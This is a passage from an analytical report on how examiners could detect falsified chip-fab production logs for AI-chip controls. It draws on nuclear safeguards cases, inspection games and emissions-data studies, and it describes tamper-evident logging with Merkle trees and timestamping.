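Chinese fabs have been replacing foreign tools and materials with domestic ones, partly because of export controls, so fewer foreign companies have records about them. But the share of tools that a fab buys domestically is a poor guide to how much evidence an examiner loses, because the fab can send hidden wafers along whichever route leaves no foreign record.

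Suppose two Chinese fabs each buy half their tools from domestic companies. The first uses domestic tools for all its etching and cleaning and foreign ones for all its lithography and deposition. Every wafer has to go through foreign tools, so their makers' records could reveal hidden output. The second fab has both domestic and foreign tools for every step. It can run declared wafers on the foreign tools and hidden ones on the domestic tools, and the foreign toolmakers' records will match the fab's log.

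The examiner can still put an upper limit on the number of wafers the second fab could have hidden. If its domestic lithography tools could handle at most 100,000 passes a year and the log already records 60,000, they had room for only 40,000 more. At five passes per wafer, that is at most 8,000 hidden wafers. For this estimate, the examiner needs a reliable figure for the tools' speed and has to be sure that the equipment list is complete.

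The same applies to materials. A fab that buys 90% of its blank wafers abroad could make hidden chips from the other 10%. So for each step and each material, the examiner should check whether the fab had any domestic source in the year being examined. Advanced lithography is probably the best step to check, because it is one of the hardest to move to domestic tools. Earlier years may also be easier to check than recent ones, because the fab had fewer domestic alternatives then, but only if the foreign companies still have their records.

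### A production line that appears in no record

A fab's operator could also make hidden chips on an undeclared line in another building, with its own tools, materials and power supply. The declared fab's log, counters and bills would all be accurate. In the algebra above, h is zero for each of them, so even perfectly protected records would not reveal the hidden chips.

Sampling the declared wafers doesn't help either. Norman writes in *The effectiveness of sampling plans* that the IAEA's plans aim for a specified probability of detecting falsified operator reports. But an item that the operator never reported can't be in the sample. Dresher (1962) warned in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* that a state might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their samples. One of his examples was items from an assembly line under a treaty that limited military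 production.

To find a hidden line, the examiner has to start from the suppliers. If a toolmaker delivered 60 etching tools to a country and the known fabs have 52, the other eight need an explanation. Counting tools this way works best for those that few companies make and that are hard to buy second-hand. The examiner can also compare a blank wafer supplier's total sales with its customers' combined needs. An electricity company's list of large customers may also include a building that uses power around the clock but isn't on the fab's list of sites.

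The hidden line would have to be nearly complete. If it had no lithography tools, its wafers would have to be sent to the declared fab for patterning, which would raise the counters there. The examiner can therefore concentrate on the steps with the scarcest tools. If the country makes all the tools itself, the only remaining sources may be intelligence, satellite images or a whistleblower.

### A claim that the records were lost

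Losing a record can be as useful to a forger as changing it. In the example with three sources, the fab could hide 30,000 wafers if the supplier reported that a flood had destroyed its invoices, because the log and the counters would still agree. Bi and Zhang describe the equivalent for a power grid, where an attacker can falsify a group of readings undetectably if the operator needs those readings to work out the state of the grid.

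Honest organisations lose records too. The Norwegian reactor ran from 1966 to 2018, and Reistad and colleagues found that no regulation specified how long its operator had to keep operating records. Most of the records survived, but the remaining paper rolls from the reactor's chart recorders covered only 2008 to 2013.

Whatever the reason for a loss of records, the examiner should calculate what falsification they could still detect from the remaining ones. If all of those belong to the fab, their agreement is no evidence that the declared output is true. The loss of the fab's own copies may hardly matter if a foreign supplier's invoices remain. The examiner should decide separately, when reaching a verdict, whether the claim of loss counts against the fab.

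### What inspection games add

Inspection games are mathematical models of an inspector and an operator who may break the rules, each planning for what the other might do. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where nobody is trying to outwit the inspector. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats data verification as a game because the operator can choose how to manipulate the data.

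*Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* explains that when nuclear inspectors find no significant difference between the operator's data and their own measurements, they use the operator's data for the material balance. The operator can therefore leave some of the missing material as an unexplained loss and cover up the rest with false data, hoping that neither part is large enough to raise an alarm.

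A fab could do the same with blank wafers. Suppose it used 1,500 blanks for hidden chips and overstated its closing stock by 750. Its own figures would then leave 750 blanks unexplained, and the examiner's stock count would find another 750 missing. If each check has a standard error of 500, each discrepancy is 1.5 standard errors, below the usual alarm limit of 1.645. The two discrepancies add up to 1,500 blanks however the fab divides the total. If the errors are independent, that sum is 2.1 standard errors, which is enough for an alarm. *Verification of the near real time accountancy data* reports that a combined test of this kind is the best for a single period under suitable assumptions, and extends the analysis to a series of periods in which the operator keeps its false data consistent.

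The examiner may do better to leave out the operator's figures. Avenhaus and Canty show in *On the Relevance of Reported Data for Material Balance Verification* that an inspector who can verify all the reported data independently should calculate the balance from the inspector's own data alone. This is a reason not to average a fab's log with other sources when estimating true output, since the log would pull the estimate towards the declared figure, as it did in the earlier example.

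Game theory can also indicate how good the checks have to be. In a simple model from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, an operator gains d from an undetected violation, loses b if the inspector detects it, and gets zero for obeying the rules. If β is the chance that a violation goes undetected, obeying the rules is the better choice when

β < b / (b + d)

The inspector has to catch more than half of all violations if the gain equals the penalty, and more than 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. The table applies this to the fab that hid 10% of its output, using the detection probabilities from the combined test.

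| Evidence available | Chance of detection | Obeying pays if the gain is less than |
|---|---|---|
| All four sources, none altered | 99% | 99 times the penalty |
| Photoresist, electricity and parts | 75% | 3 times the penalty |
| The same three with a shared error of 5% | 45% | 0.8 times the penalty |
| All records falsified consistently | 5% | 0.05 times the penalty |

The 5% in the last row is the false-alarm rate, because a consistently false set of records is no more likely to fail the test than an honest one. The hard part of using the formula is estimating d and b. A government that believes a secret stock of AI chips is vital to its security may value the stock far more than it fears any penalty, and then only near-certain detection would deter it.

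If the fab always obeyed the rules, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would prefer not to inspect. But then the fab could cheat without being caught. In Avenhaus's model, the inspector can solve this problem by committing to inspect every time and announcing the false-alarm rate in advance. A higher rate makes the test more likely to catch a violation, so the inspector chooses one just high enough that the fab no longer gains by cheating.

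If the test is announced, a forger also learns how much it can hide without exceeding the limit. The examiner can reduce this risk by publishing the rules of the test but keeping secret which suppliers have already handed over their records. A fab with 30 suppliers would then have to persuade all of them to falsify their invoices, because it couldn't know whose records the examiner already had.

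## Deciding whether a mismatch means falsification

When a supplier's genuine invoices don't match a fab's log, at least one figure must be wrong, but honest fabs also record wrong figures. If 100 of 2,000 yearly logs are falsified, a test that flags 75% of falsified logs and 5% of honest ones will flag 75 falsified logs and 95 honest ones. A flagged log is then still slightly more likely to be honest than falsified.

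The examiner therefore has to follow up any serious mismatch before accusing anyone. Nobody seems to have published standards for doing this at a fab. The best guides are cases from other fields, and several of those ended without a clear answer.

### What each explanation predicts

In the earlier blank-wafer example, purchases implied that the fab had used 1,500 more new blanks than its log accounted for. Hidden production would explain the difference, but so would several honest mistakes.

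| Explanation | Extra passes on the tools | When the difference arises | Record to request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone miscounted the stock | None | At one stock count, and it reverses at the next | Auditors' count sheets |
| The fab reused fewer reclaimed wafers than it estimated | None | All year, in step with test-wafer use | Reclaiming company's invoices |
| Staff sent blanks to a sister fab | None | On a few delivery dates | Gate records and the sister fab's starts |
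| Wafers broke and nobody logged them | Only at steps before the breakage | After faults | Maintenance entries and the waste contractor's receipts |
| Engineers ran development lots in a separate system | On most or all of the route | Before a new product or process | Development records and the wafers themselves |
| The fab hid production | On the whole route | At any time | Electrical test files and packaging receipts |

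The tool counters are a good place to start because they help distinguish between many of these explanations. If no group of tools has extra passes, the blanks probably never went through the declared line, and the examiner can check the stock counts next. If every group has enough extra passes for about 1,500 wafers, the only remaining explanations are development lots and hidden production.

Several small causes can also add up to a large mismatch. An honest fab might have miscounted 600 blanks, reused 500 fewer reclaimed wafers than it estimated, and broken 400 wafers without logging them. But a dishonest fab could pick three such numbers to fit any total, so the examiner needs separate evidence for each.

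For the same reason, it helps to get the fab's explanation in writing before the fab learns what the other records show. If the fab says that engineers ran development lots in March and April, the extra passes should date from those months, and extra passes in October would refute the explanation. People misremember, so one wrong answer isn't proof of lying, but the fab should have to support its second explanation with more evidence than its first.

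If the fab says it still has the 1,500 development wafers, the examiner can ask to see them. Suppose the fab kept 1,350 and sold the chips from the other 150. If the examiner picks 50 wafer codes at random from the fab's list, the chance that the fab can show all 50 wafers is about 0.5%. The examiner should also compare the codes with the blank-wafer supplier's list, because the fab could engrave false codes on old test wafers.

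### South Africa's uranium

Inspectors could test South Africa's explanation for its missing uranium. After joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, South Africa gave the IAEA thousands of pages of records about its weapons programme. The records implied that it should have had more highly enriched uranium than it declared, although the difference was well within the 526-kilogram uncertainty mentioned earlier.

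Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, shows where the uncertainty came from. The operators of the enrichment plant had measured its enriched uranium precisely. They paid little attention to the tails, the depleted uranium left over, which they stored in layers in some 600 cylinders without weighing or analysing it accurately. They estimated that the tails contained 0.456% uranium-235 on average, with a standard error of 0.071 percentage points. For about 370,600 kilograms of tails, that error comes to:

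370,600 × 0.00071 = 263 kilograms of uranium-235

The reported 526 kilograms is twice this amount. The government said the reported figure was more than five times the actual discrepancy, so Cochran inferred that 88 to 105 kilograms were missing, enough for about two more weapons. The government said the missing uranium was in the tails.

The discrepancy was less than half a standard error, so the declaration easily passed the usual statistical test, as almost any declaration would have. By the 3.3 rule from the combined test, a shortfall would have been caught 95% of the time only if it reached about 870 kilograms, which is more than the total of about 758 kilograms of uranium-235 that Cochran estimated South Africa had produced for weapons.

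Remeasuring the tails was a fair test of the government's explanation because, as Cochran points out, a more accurate figure was as likely to increase the discrepancy as to reduce it. When inspectors later measured the waste, they accounted for all the uranium.

Scrap and test wafers resemble the uranium tails in the South African case, because a fab has little reason to count them carefully and can easily blame them for a discrepancy. South Africa still had its cylinders of tails, so they could be remeasured, but a fab may have crushed its scrap or sent it for reclaiming, in which case the examiner can't check it.

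### North Korea's plutonium

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. It declared 84 grams, according to Göttsche in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*. Inspectors measured the isotopes in this plutonium and in the separation waste. The share of plutonium-240 grows as fuel stays in a reactor, so it helps to identify the batch. If there had been only one batch, the plutonium and the waste should have had the same share. Inspectors found 2.4% in the plutonium and about 2.25% in the waste.

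A bookkeeping mistake cannot change the isotopes in a waste tank. A measurement error could have produced the difference, but other samples also contradicted North Korea's declaration. *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (Christensen, Huber and Jaffke, 2013) reports that these samples indicated at least three separation campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. There were signs that North Korea had not expected inspectors to learn so much from samples.

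The isotopes were much better evidence that undeclared plutonium existed than of how much there was. Suppose all the waste went into one tank and each campaign left the same fraction of its plutonium there. If the undeclared plutonium contained 2.20% plutonium-240, there must have been about 250 grams of it, three times the declared batch, but if it contained 2.24%, there must have been about 1.3 kilograms, 15 times the declared batch. The IAEA concluded from its evidence as a whole that North Korea had separated kilograms more plutonium than it declared, but couldn't fully reconstruct the history.

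The main suspicion concerned a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989, during which operators could have removed between half and all of the fuel. A full core would have contained about 8.8 kilograms of plutonium, according to Christensen and colleagues. Inspectors could have settled the matter by measuring the radiation from spent fuel rods, provided they knew where in the core each rod had been. Checking the reactor's power in 1992 would not have helped, because by then it would have been the same whether or not the operators had replaced the core.

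In April 1994 the operators began unloading the fuel quickly, and they appear to have deliberately destroyed the information about the rods' positions. Inspectors could watch but couldn't take useful measurements. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said the ability to resolve the question had been "seriously eroded".

Measuring more isotopes might have revealed more. Göttsche simulates a state that declares a reactor campaign from ten years ago but hides one from 30 years ago that produced weapons-grade plutonium. Measuring several isotopes in the waste was enough to work out when each campaign took place and how heavily the reactor had used its fuel. Knowing about the declared campaign also made the estimate for the hidden one more precise. An examiner at a fab can similarly use the parts of the log that other records confirm to narrow down what is missing.

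Finished chips could provide similar evidence. Many chipmakers store in each chip a code that identifies its lot and wafer. If an examiner buys a chip on the open market and its wafer is not in the log, a storeroom miscount can't explain the omission. The examiner would still have to rule out a counterfeit or a misread code, and would know of only one unlogged wafer.

### Interviews and original documents

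When Reistad and colleagues reviewed the records of Norway's JEEP II research reactor in 2021, an experienced member of its staff helped them find and interpret the data. Without such help, ordinary events can look suspicious. Operators used the reactor to make isotopes and treat silicon as well as for experiments, and they routinely stopped it several times a day. A reviewer who didn't know this might find its six shutdowns on 6 February 2010 suspicious.

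The paper temperature chart and the digital radiation record both showed when the reactor was running. Its capacity factor that day, meaning its output as a share of its output at constant full power, was 67.1%. That equals 16.1 hours at full power, which leaves 7.9 hours for the six shutdowns, or about 79 minutes each. This is plausible because such shutdowns typically lasted 40 to 180 minutes. The capacity factor for the whole week was 66.9%.

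This is one of the closest parallels to checking a fab's log because it compares routine operating records instead of physical samples. However, a 2-megawatt reactor is far simpler than a fab with 1,000 tools. The exercise is evidence that old records can be enough to reconstruct a week of operation, but it didn't test whether the method would catch a forger, because nobody had forged any of the records.

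At a fab, the examiner should interview people separately and ask open questions before showing them any documents. "What was this tool doing in October?" is a better first question than "Were these development lots?" Technicians and shipping clerks may be more helpful than managers, because they remember particular faults and deliveries and may not know which answer would suit the fab. The examiner can then check their accounts against shift rosters and service reports.

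A modern fab keeps few records on paper, but it may still have maintenance notebooks, signed delivery notes and labels on replaced parts. If one of these may be forged, specialists can examine the original. Reistad and colleagues explain that paper is hard to date directly over short periods, and that a forger might have old unused paper. Ink is often more useful.

Inspecting fab tools is less informative than inspecting a reactor. Göttsche describes how samples from permanent parts of a reactor core can sometimes show how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime. In a fab, technicians regularly replace the parts that wear, so the tools contain little physical evidence of what happened years ago.

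### The United States' missing plutonium

Some honestly kept accounts never balance. In 2009 the United States had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records implied, a shortfall of roughly 2% of all the plutonium it had produced. Göttsche writes that it is unclear whether any of the missing material ever existed.

In a 2012 report that Göttsche summarises, the US Department of Energy listed many possible causes of the discrepancy, including inaccurate measurements, material stuck in pipes and tanks, unmeasured spills, and recording and rounding errors. The department traced 68% of the discrepancy to the period before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. This supports an innocent explanation but doesn't rule out theft, which would also have been hardest to detect in those years.

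In 1996 the government estimated that 3.4 tonnes of plutonium had gone into waste, but it later raised the estimate to 12.7 tonnes. Of the increase, 3.7 tonnes was material it already knew about but had not classified as waste. The other 5.6 tonnes changed the account by more than twice the amount still missing.

At a fab, the examiner can likewise check whether a discrepancy shrinks when record-keeping improves. Suppose a fab can't account for 2.5% of its blanks each year, and in 2021 it installs sorters that read every wafer's code. If poor counting caused the discrepancy, it should fall sharply in 2022. If it stays at 2.5%, the fab needs another explanation.

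### Emission monitors at Chinese power plants

Researchers compared automatic records from coal power plants in China with an outside source that the plants could not alter. Monitors in the chimneys recorded sulphur dioxide concentrations every hour. In July 2014, the limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted or populous "key regions".

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected data from the monitors at 256 plants in four provinces. Thirty-five of these plants each had at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres, so a NASA satellite could provide a reasonable check on their data.

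| | Most regions | Key regions |
|---|---|---|
| New limit (milligrams per cubic metre) | 200 | 50 |
| Fall according to the plants' monitors | 28% | 40% |
| Fall according to the satellite | 19% | None |

These are ordinary percentages. The paper uses logarithmic units, in which the 40% fall is 51%.

The evidence is weaker than the contrast between 40% and nothing suggests. In the paper's units, the reported fall inside the key regions was 51%, with a standard error of 24 percentage points. The satellite detected 64% of the reported fall outside those regions, so it should have detected a fall of about 33% inside them. Its figure was close to zero, with a standard error of 10 points. The gap is more than three standard errors counting only the satellite's error, but about 1.8 after including the error in the reported fall, if the two errors are independent.

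Karplus and colleagues tested several innocent explanations for the mismatch. To check whether other power plants were affecting the satellite readings, they kept only plants that made up at least 70% of local capacity. The mismatch in the key regions remained, while elsewhere the monitors and the satellite now agreed almost perfectly, at 27% each. Leaving out the winter months, when heating boilers run, made little difference. Monitors at nearby factories showed no significant change in emissions.

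The researchers could not rule out one explanation other than false data: plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. They therefore called the mismatch only "suggestive of misreporting", and thought that manipulation was far from universal. That seems right, since about half the hourly readings in the key regions were above the new limit soon after the deadline, and a plant freely inventing data would have had little reason to report such readings.

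The plants' monitors resemble a fab's production log because the owner controls them, and a boiler without a monitor resembles an undeclared tool. No satellite counts wafers, but an examiner can still make the same comparison between places with different incentives to cheat. Suppose a quota on AI chips begins in July, and unexplained passes rise from 0.5% to 3% that month on the tools that make AI chips but not on others. A general counting error would explain this poorly, but a change in recipes might explain it well, so the examiner should check the recipes next.

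### Low yield or false yield at a chip fab

The closest case to a false fab log is an unconfirmed allegation about Samsung's foundry (contract chipmaking) business. Wccftech's *Samsung Investigating Fraudulent 4nm Advanced Chip Technology Yields* relayed a Korean report that the company was investigating whether the yield figures for its most advanced chips were genuine and where the money for improving yields had gone. The suspicion reportedly arose because deliveries fell short of orders.

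Daum News' *Samsung initiates comprehensive review of smartphone business* (2022) supports part of this. It reports that the company's auditors investigated the foundry after reports of lower-than-expected yields. But low yields are a good reason to investigate even if every figure is true. Park and Kim, in *[Concall] Samsung Electronics "Foundry Yield Stabilization... Confident in Memory Superiority" (Comprehensive)*, report that Samsung publicly said in April 2022 that its 5-nanometre process had reached a mature yield, and that its 4-nanometre process had started slowly but was improving as expected.

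In June, KED Global's *Samsung Elec. executes surprise chip executive reshuffle* (2022) reported that Samsung had replaced ten senior semiconductor executives, including the head of the foundry. Its sources blamed the low yield of a new phone processor and did not mention false figures. The public evidence is therefore enough to conclude that Samsung had yield problems and investigated them, but not that anyone lied about them.

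An examiner with access to such a fab could use the electrical test results for each wafer. Suppose managers report 36 working chips per wafer, and the fab makes 1,000 wafers but delivers only 27,000 chips. If the test files show an average of 27 working chips per wafer, someone inflated the reported yield. If they show 36, the other 9,000 chips may have failed during packaging, may still be in a warehouse, or may have gone to another buyer. An export-control official would want to rule out another buyer.

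A similar comparison is possible in drug factories. US rules require them to keep a log for each major piece of equipment, with the date, time, product and lot number of every batch. An inspector can compare this log with the factory's separate record of how it made each batch. If the batch record shows a mixer in use from 9 to 11 in the morning and the equipment log shows staff cleaning it at that time, one of the records is wrong. But the factory writes both, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than a match with a customer's receipts.

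### How much weight a missing record can bear

The record that would settle a mismatch is sometimes missing. How much this counts against the fab depends on a ratio:

weight = chance of the loss if the log is false / chance of the loss if the log is honest

If a fab deleted all its trace data after three months under an old rule, the data would be missing whether or not the fab had falsified its records. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the gap isn't evidence either way. The same is true of the many early records of highly enriched uranium that Britain destroyed, if officials destroyed them under routine rules.

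Now suppose the fab normally loses 10% of its monthly trace summaries, and the summary for the suspect tool and month is missing. The examiner thinks a forger would have deleted it half the time. The ratio is 50% to 10%, or 5. In the example of 2,000 logs at the beginning of this section, the missing summary would raise the chance that a log which failed the test is false from 44% to about 80%. If five summaries are missing because one server failed, the examiner should count them as one loss.

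The Chinese power plants also had gaps in their data, lasting 19 days on average, during which they reported that their pollution controls weren't working properly. Plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after a gap than before it, but little changed in other regions. This fits with manipulation, but a plant that had just repaired its pollution controls would also have reported lower emissions.

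A lost record counts for much more if it disappeared after the examiner asked for it. North Korea's operators unloaded the reactor while the IAEA was trying to resolve that question. The loss of the rods' positions was evidence of obstruction, but it didn't show how much plutonium was involved. The 8.8 kilogram figure was an upper limit based on what the core could contain, much as the capacity of the domestic tools limited the number of hidden wafers in the earlier example.

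Whether a mismatch suggests falsification also depends on the fab's legal duties. Göttsche notes that states have no legal obligation to give the IAEA the details it needs about their past nuclear activities. An agreement on AI chips could avoid this problem by listing the records that fabs must keep and hand over, and by stating what the examiner may conclude if a fab refuses.

### Stating the verdict

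The IAEA must address every anomaly, discrepancy and inconsistency it finds before it concludes that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. A fab examiner could never finish under such a rule, because an honest fab can fail more than 100 monthly tool tests a year by chance. The examiner should instead require a full explanation only for mismatches that could represent at least a set number of chips. At 30 working chips per wafer, a mismatch of 1,500 wafers could represent 45,000 chips, enough for more than four data centres of the smallest size that satellites can reliably detect.

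Göttsche applies the same reasoning to North Korea. If its stocks are roughly 35 kilograms of plutonium and 750 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, errors of 10% and 20%, respectively, would leave about seven warheads in doubt. Inspectors could not rule out a single hidden warhead, so it is more useful to ask whether a militarily significant number could be missing.

The examiner's confidence also depends on how common falsification seemed before anyone looked at the evidence. Suppose a false log is 15 times as likely as an honest one to fail the purchase test, and extra passes along the whole route are 12 times as likely if the log is false. If the two findings have no common cause, together they are 180 times as likely with a false log as with an honest one.

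| Chance that the log was false before the tests | After the purchase test | After finding the extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 65% |
| 5% | 44% | 90% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |

Past experience is a poor guide to how likely falsification was before the mismatch was found. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest nuclear verification systems, which detected them all. But that count wouldn't include undetected violations, and weaker systems repeatedly missed secret nuclear facilities. Since governments will disagree about this starting probability, the examiner should publish the strength of the evidence separately, so that each government can combine it with its own estimate.

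In words, the verdict could be one of these:

| Verdict | When it applies | Comparable case |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | An innocent cause has passed a test that it could have failed | South Africa, after inspectors measured the waste |
| Unexplained | Innocent causes are plausible, but nobody can confirm them | The United States' plutonium |
| Suspicious | The mismatch appears where cheating would pay, and most innocent causes have failed tests | Chinese power plants in the key regions |
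| False | No plausible innocent cause is left, even if the amount is unknown | North Korea |
| Untested | Nobody independent has compared the records | The allegation about Samsung's yields |

The strength of evidence needed for a verdict should depend on its consequences. A suspicious mismatch is enough to justify asking for more records, which is only a small burden on an honest fab. A verdict that could lead to sanctions or the collapse of a treaty would need far stronger evidence.

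Finding that the log is false also does not establish who falsified it or why. An engineer may have inflated yields to meet a target, or a technician may have hidden broken wafers from a manager. If the missing wafers are in the scrap bin, the log is false but there are no hidden chips.

For the fab with 1,500 unexplained blanks, suppose the standard error is 500 wafers and the fab can't produce the development wafers it says it kept. The examiner might write that the log probably omits between 500 and 2,500 finished wafers, or 15,000 to 75,000 chips. The examiner should put the chance that the log is false at about 90%, noting that this assumes 5% of such logs are false to begin with. The examiner should also name the evidence that would change the verdict, here the missing wafers with codes that match the supplier's list.

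## Fixing records in advance so that later edits show

An examiner who reads a five-year-old production log can rarely be sure that nobody has edited it since. A fab can remove most of that doubt by publishing short fingerprints of its records while the records are new. The technique is cheap and more than 30 years old, but it can reveal only edits made after the fab publishes the fingerprint.

### What a hash does

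A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single character gives a completely different one. If a fab publishes the hash of its March log on 1 April, an examiner can hash the surviving file years later and check whether the hashes match.

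Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, so publishing the hash normally reveals nothing about the file's contents. Short records are an exception because an outsider can guess them. If a record contains only a lot number and a wafer count from 1 to 25, a competitor who knows the lot number can hash all 25 possibilities and see which one matches. The fab can prevent this by adding a long, secret random number to each record before hashing it, but it must then keep that number with the record.

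The fab itself might try to prepare a true and a false version of a record with the same hash, so that it could present either one later. Philippe, Glaser and Felten estimate in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for an n-bit hash. For a 256-bit hash, a computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need about ten trillion years. Older hash functions can be much weaker. For one of them, SHA-1, researchers have produced two different PDF files with the same hash.

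### A tree of four lot records

To check one lot against a single hash of the whole log, the examiner would need the entire file, including the records of every other customer's products. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one is left. The fab has to publish only this last hash, called the root.

Suppose the fab ships four lots in a day, including lot 4417 from the earlier example, and someone later changes that lot's shipment record from 25 wafers to 22. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters.

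| Part of the tree | What the fab hashes | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 4415 | Its record | 3f9a | 3f9a |
| Lot 4416 | Its record | b07c | b07c |
| Lot 4417 | Its record | 51e2 | **e46d** |
| Lot 4418 | Its record | c8d4 | c8d4 |
| Left pair | The hashes of 4415 and 4416 | 9e15 | 9e15 |
| Right pair | The hashes of 4417 and 4418 | 2ab7 | **7108** |
| Root | The hashes of both pairs | 60f3 | **d95b** |

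The edit changes every hash between lot 4417 and the root, so the new root no longer matches the published one. If the examiner also has the original hashes from inside the tree, they can find the altered lot by comparing those hashes with the new ones. Of the two pairs, only the right one has a different hash, and within it only lot 4417's hash has changed.

To prove that the original record of lot 4417 was in the tree, the fab shows the examiner that record and two hashes, c8d4 and 9e15, and keeps the other three records secret. The examiner hashes the record to get 51e2, combines that hash with c8d4 to get 2ab7, and combines 9e15 with 2ab7 to get 60f3, which matches the published root.

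Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof that a record was in the tree. A fab that sends 5,000 wafers a month through 400 steps, with a start and a finish message at each, produces 4 million messages a month. Proving that one of them was in the tree takes 22 hashes.

### Proving the date

The root also needs a reliable date, because a fab that kept the only copy could replace it along with the log. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, suggested sending the hash to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time, digitally signs the result and returns it. The service never sees the records and doesn't have to store anything, but it could help a dishonest client by signing a false date.

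Haber and Stornetta offered two ways to prevent that. In the first, each new certificate includes part of the previous client's certificate. To backdate a hash to March, the service would have to insert it into a chain whose later certificates other clients already hold. In the second, the hash determines, unpredictably, which members of a large group must sign it. If half the members were willing to lie and 60 had to sign, a forger would need to try about a billion billion versions of the document before all 60 signers came from that half.

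The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), and was still publishing its current hash in the *New York Times* in 2018. A newspaper suits this purpose because nobody can collect and alter every copy.

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added hash trees, so that one published hash could cover many clients' documents. They also explained that to prove a document existed before a certain moment, its owner must cause a public event that depends on it, such as the printing of its hash. Proving that it was created after a certain moment requires including something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

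If a hash function begins to look weak, the fab can timestamp its old certificates again with a stronger one. It has to do so before anyone breaks the old function, because after that the certificates could be forgeries.

### When the keeper of the log is the suspect

A fab might publish two roots, one for a true log and one for a false log, and later reveal whichever log suited it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, by Crosby and Wallach, describes a system for this situation, in which nobody trusts the party that keeps the log. Auditors compare the roots they have received, or the keeper publishes each root where all the auditors can see it. The keeper must also be able to prove on demand that a given record is in the log, and that the current log contains everything in an earlier version, unchanged.

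In a test with 80 million events, the proof for one event took about 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a simple chain of hashes. The prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, so it could handle a month of the fab's messages, 4 million in all, in under 40 minutes. Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to ask for the proofs, because a keeper who knows that nobody will ever check a root can tamper with the records behind it.

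### The logs that browsers rely on

Public logs of web certificates already use Merkle trees on a large scale. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the genuine site, so a wrongly issued one could help an impostor. Issuers therefore enter their certificates in these logs, where anyone can look for suspicious ones. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the issuer Let's Encrypt decided to replace its older logs because their cloud costs were approaching seven figures a year. Those costs came mainly from keeping the data in large databases. The newer design stores the tree in fixed files of 256 entries, which are much cheaper to serve.

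The older logs could also accept a certificate first and add it to the tree later, usually with a deadline of 24 hours. Several important logs missed that deadline. The newer logs reply only after adding the entry, and Google Chrome's *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* allows them a maximum delay of one minute.

A fab would need far less public storage than web certificate logs, which publish every certificate, because it would publish only roots. At 32 bytes a day, the roots would take up about 12 kilobytes a year.

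Some customers of DigiCert, another issuer, kept certificates out of the web logs to hide domain names for branding or security reasons. Chrome's rules ended that option for publicly trusted certificates in June 2026, and DigiCert tells customers who need secrecy to use private certificates instead. A fab would have less reason to ask for an exemption, since a root reveals no product names. Exempting secret products could leave out the lots that an examiner most needs to see.

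### Cankaya's proposal for TSMC

The closest proposal to this for AI chips is Naci Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Cankaya wants it to commit to its archive of the identifiers inside them, so that later edits would show.

The usual identifier is the electronic chip ID (ECID). It contains the lot and wafer number, the chip's position on the wafer, and the test program used, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips For Traceability*. The fab normally writes it during electrical tests, before cutting up the wafer. IEEE-USA InSight reported that a 2013 standard also allows the ID to include the manufacturing location, and that tools to read the ID cost less than $250.

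The ID is stored in tiny fuses that can be blown but not restored. Someone with electrical access could damage an ID by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with specialised equipment. Cankaya argues that laboratories could detect this kind of tampering.

Under the proposal, TSMC would put the IDs in a Merkle tree and publish a new root whenever it added a batch. The IDs and the size of each batch would stay secret, though TSMC could later show them to inspectors with clearance. Cankaya expects this to cost practically nothing. One aim is to stop an employee who is helping smugglers from erasing chips from the archive. It is reasonable to worry about insiders, since Taiwanese authorities detained three people in August 2025 over the alleged theft of TSMC's process secrets.

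An inspector who finds a chip in a data centre could read its ID and ask TSMC to prove that the ID was in the tree. If 2% of the chips there were missing from the archive, checking 150 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. But this works only on chips the inspector can reach. The inspector would need the whole list to learn how many chips TSMC made, because the number of entries can't be worked out from the root.

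Cankaya infers that the archive exists. The inference is plausible because chipmakers use these IDs to trace faults, but TSMC would have to confirm how far back its records go and which products they cover.

The archive might also be false already. Cankaya considers this contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and to pressure TSMC without outsiders or whistleblowers noticing. This argument is good for chips made before 2022 but weaker for later ones, because export controls have since given buyers a strong reason to want unrecorded chips. It is weaker still if the suspect is the fab's own government. Even so, a root published now would expose any changes made to the archive in a future dispute, when the incentive to falsify it might be greater.

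### Declarations that a state reveals in stages

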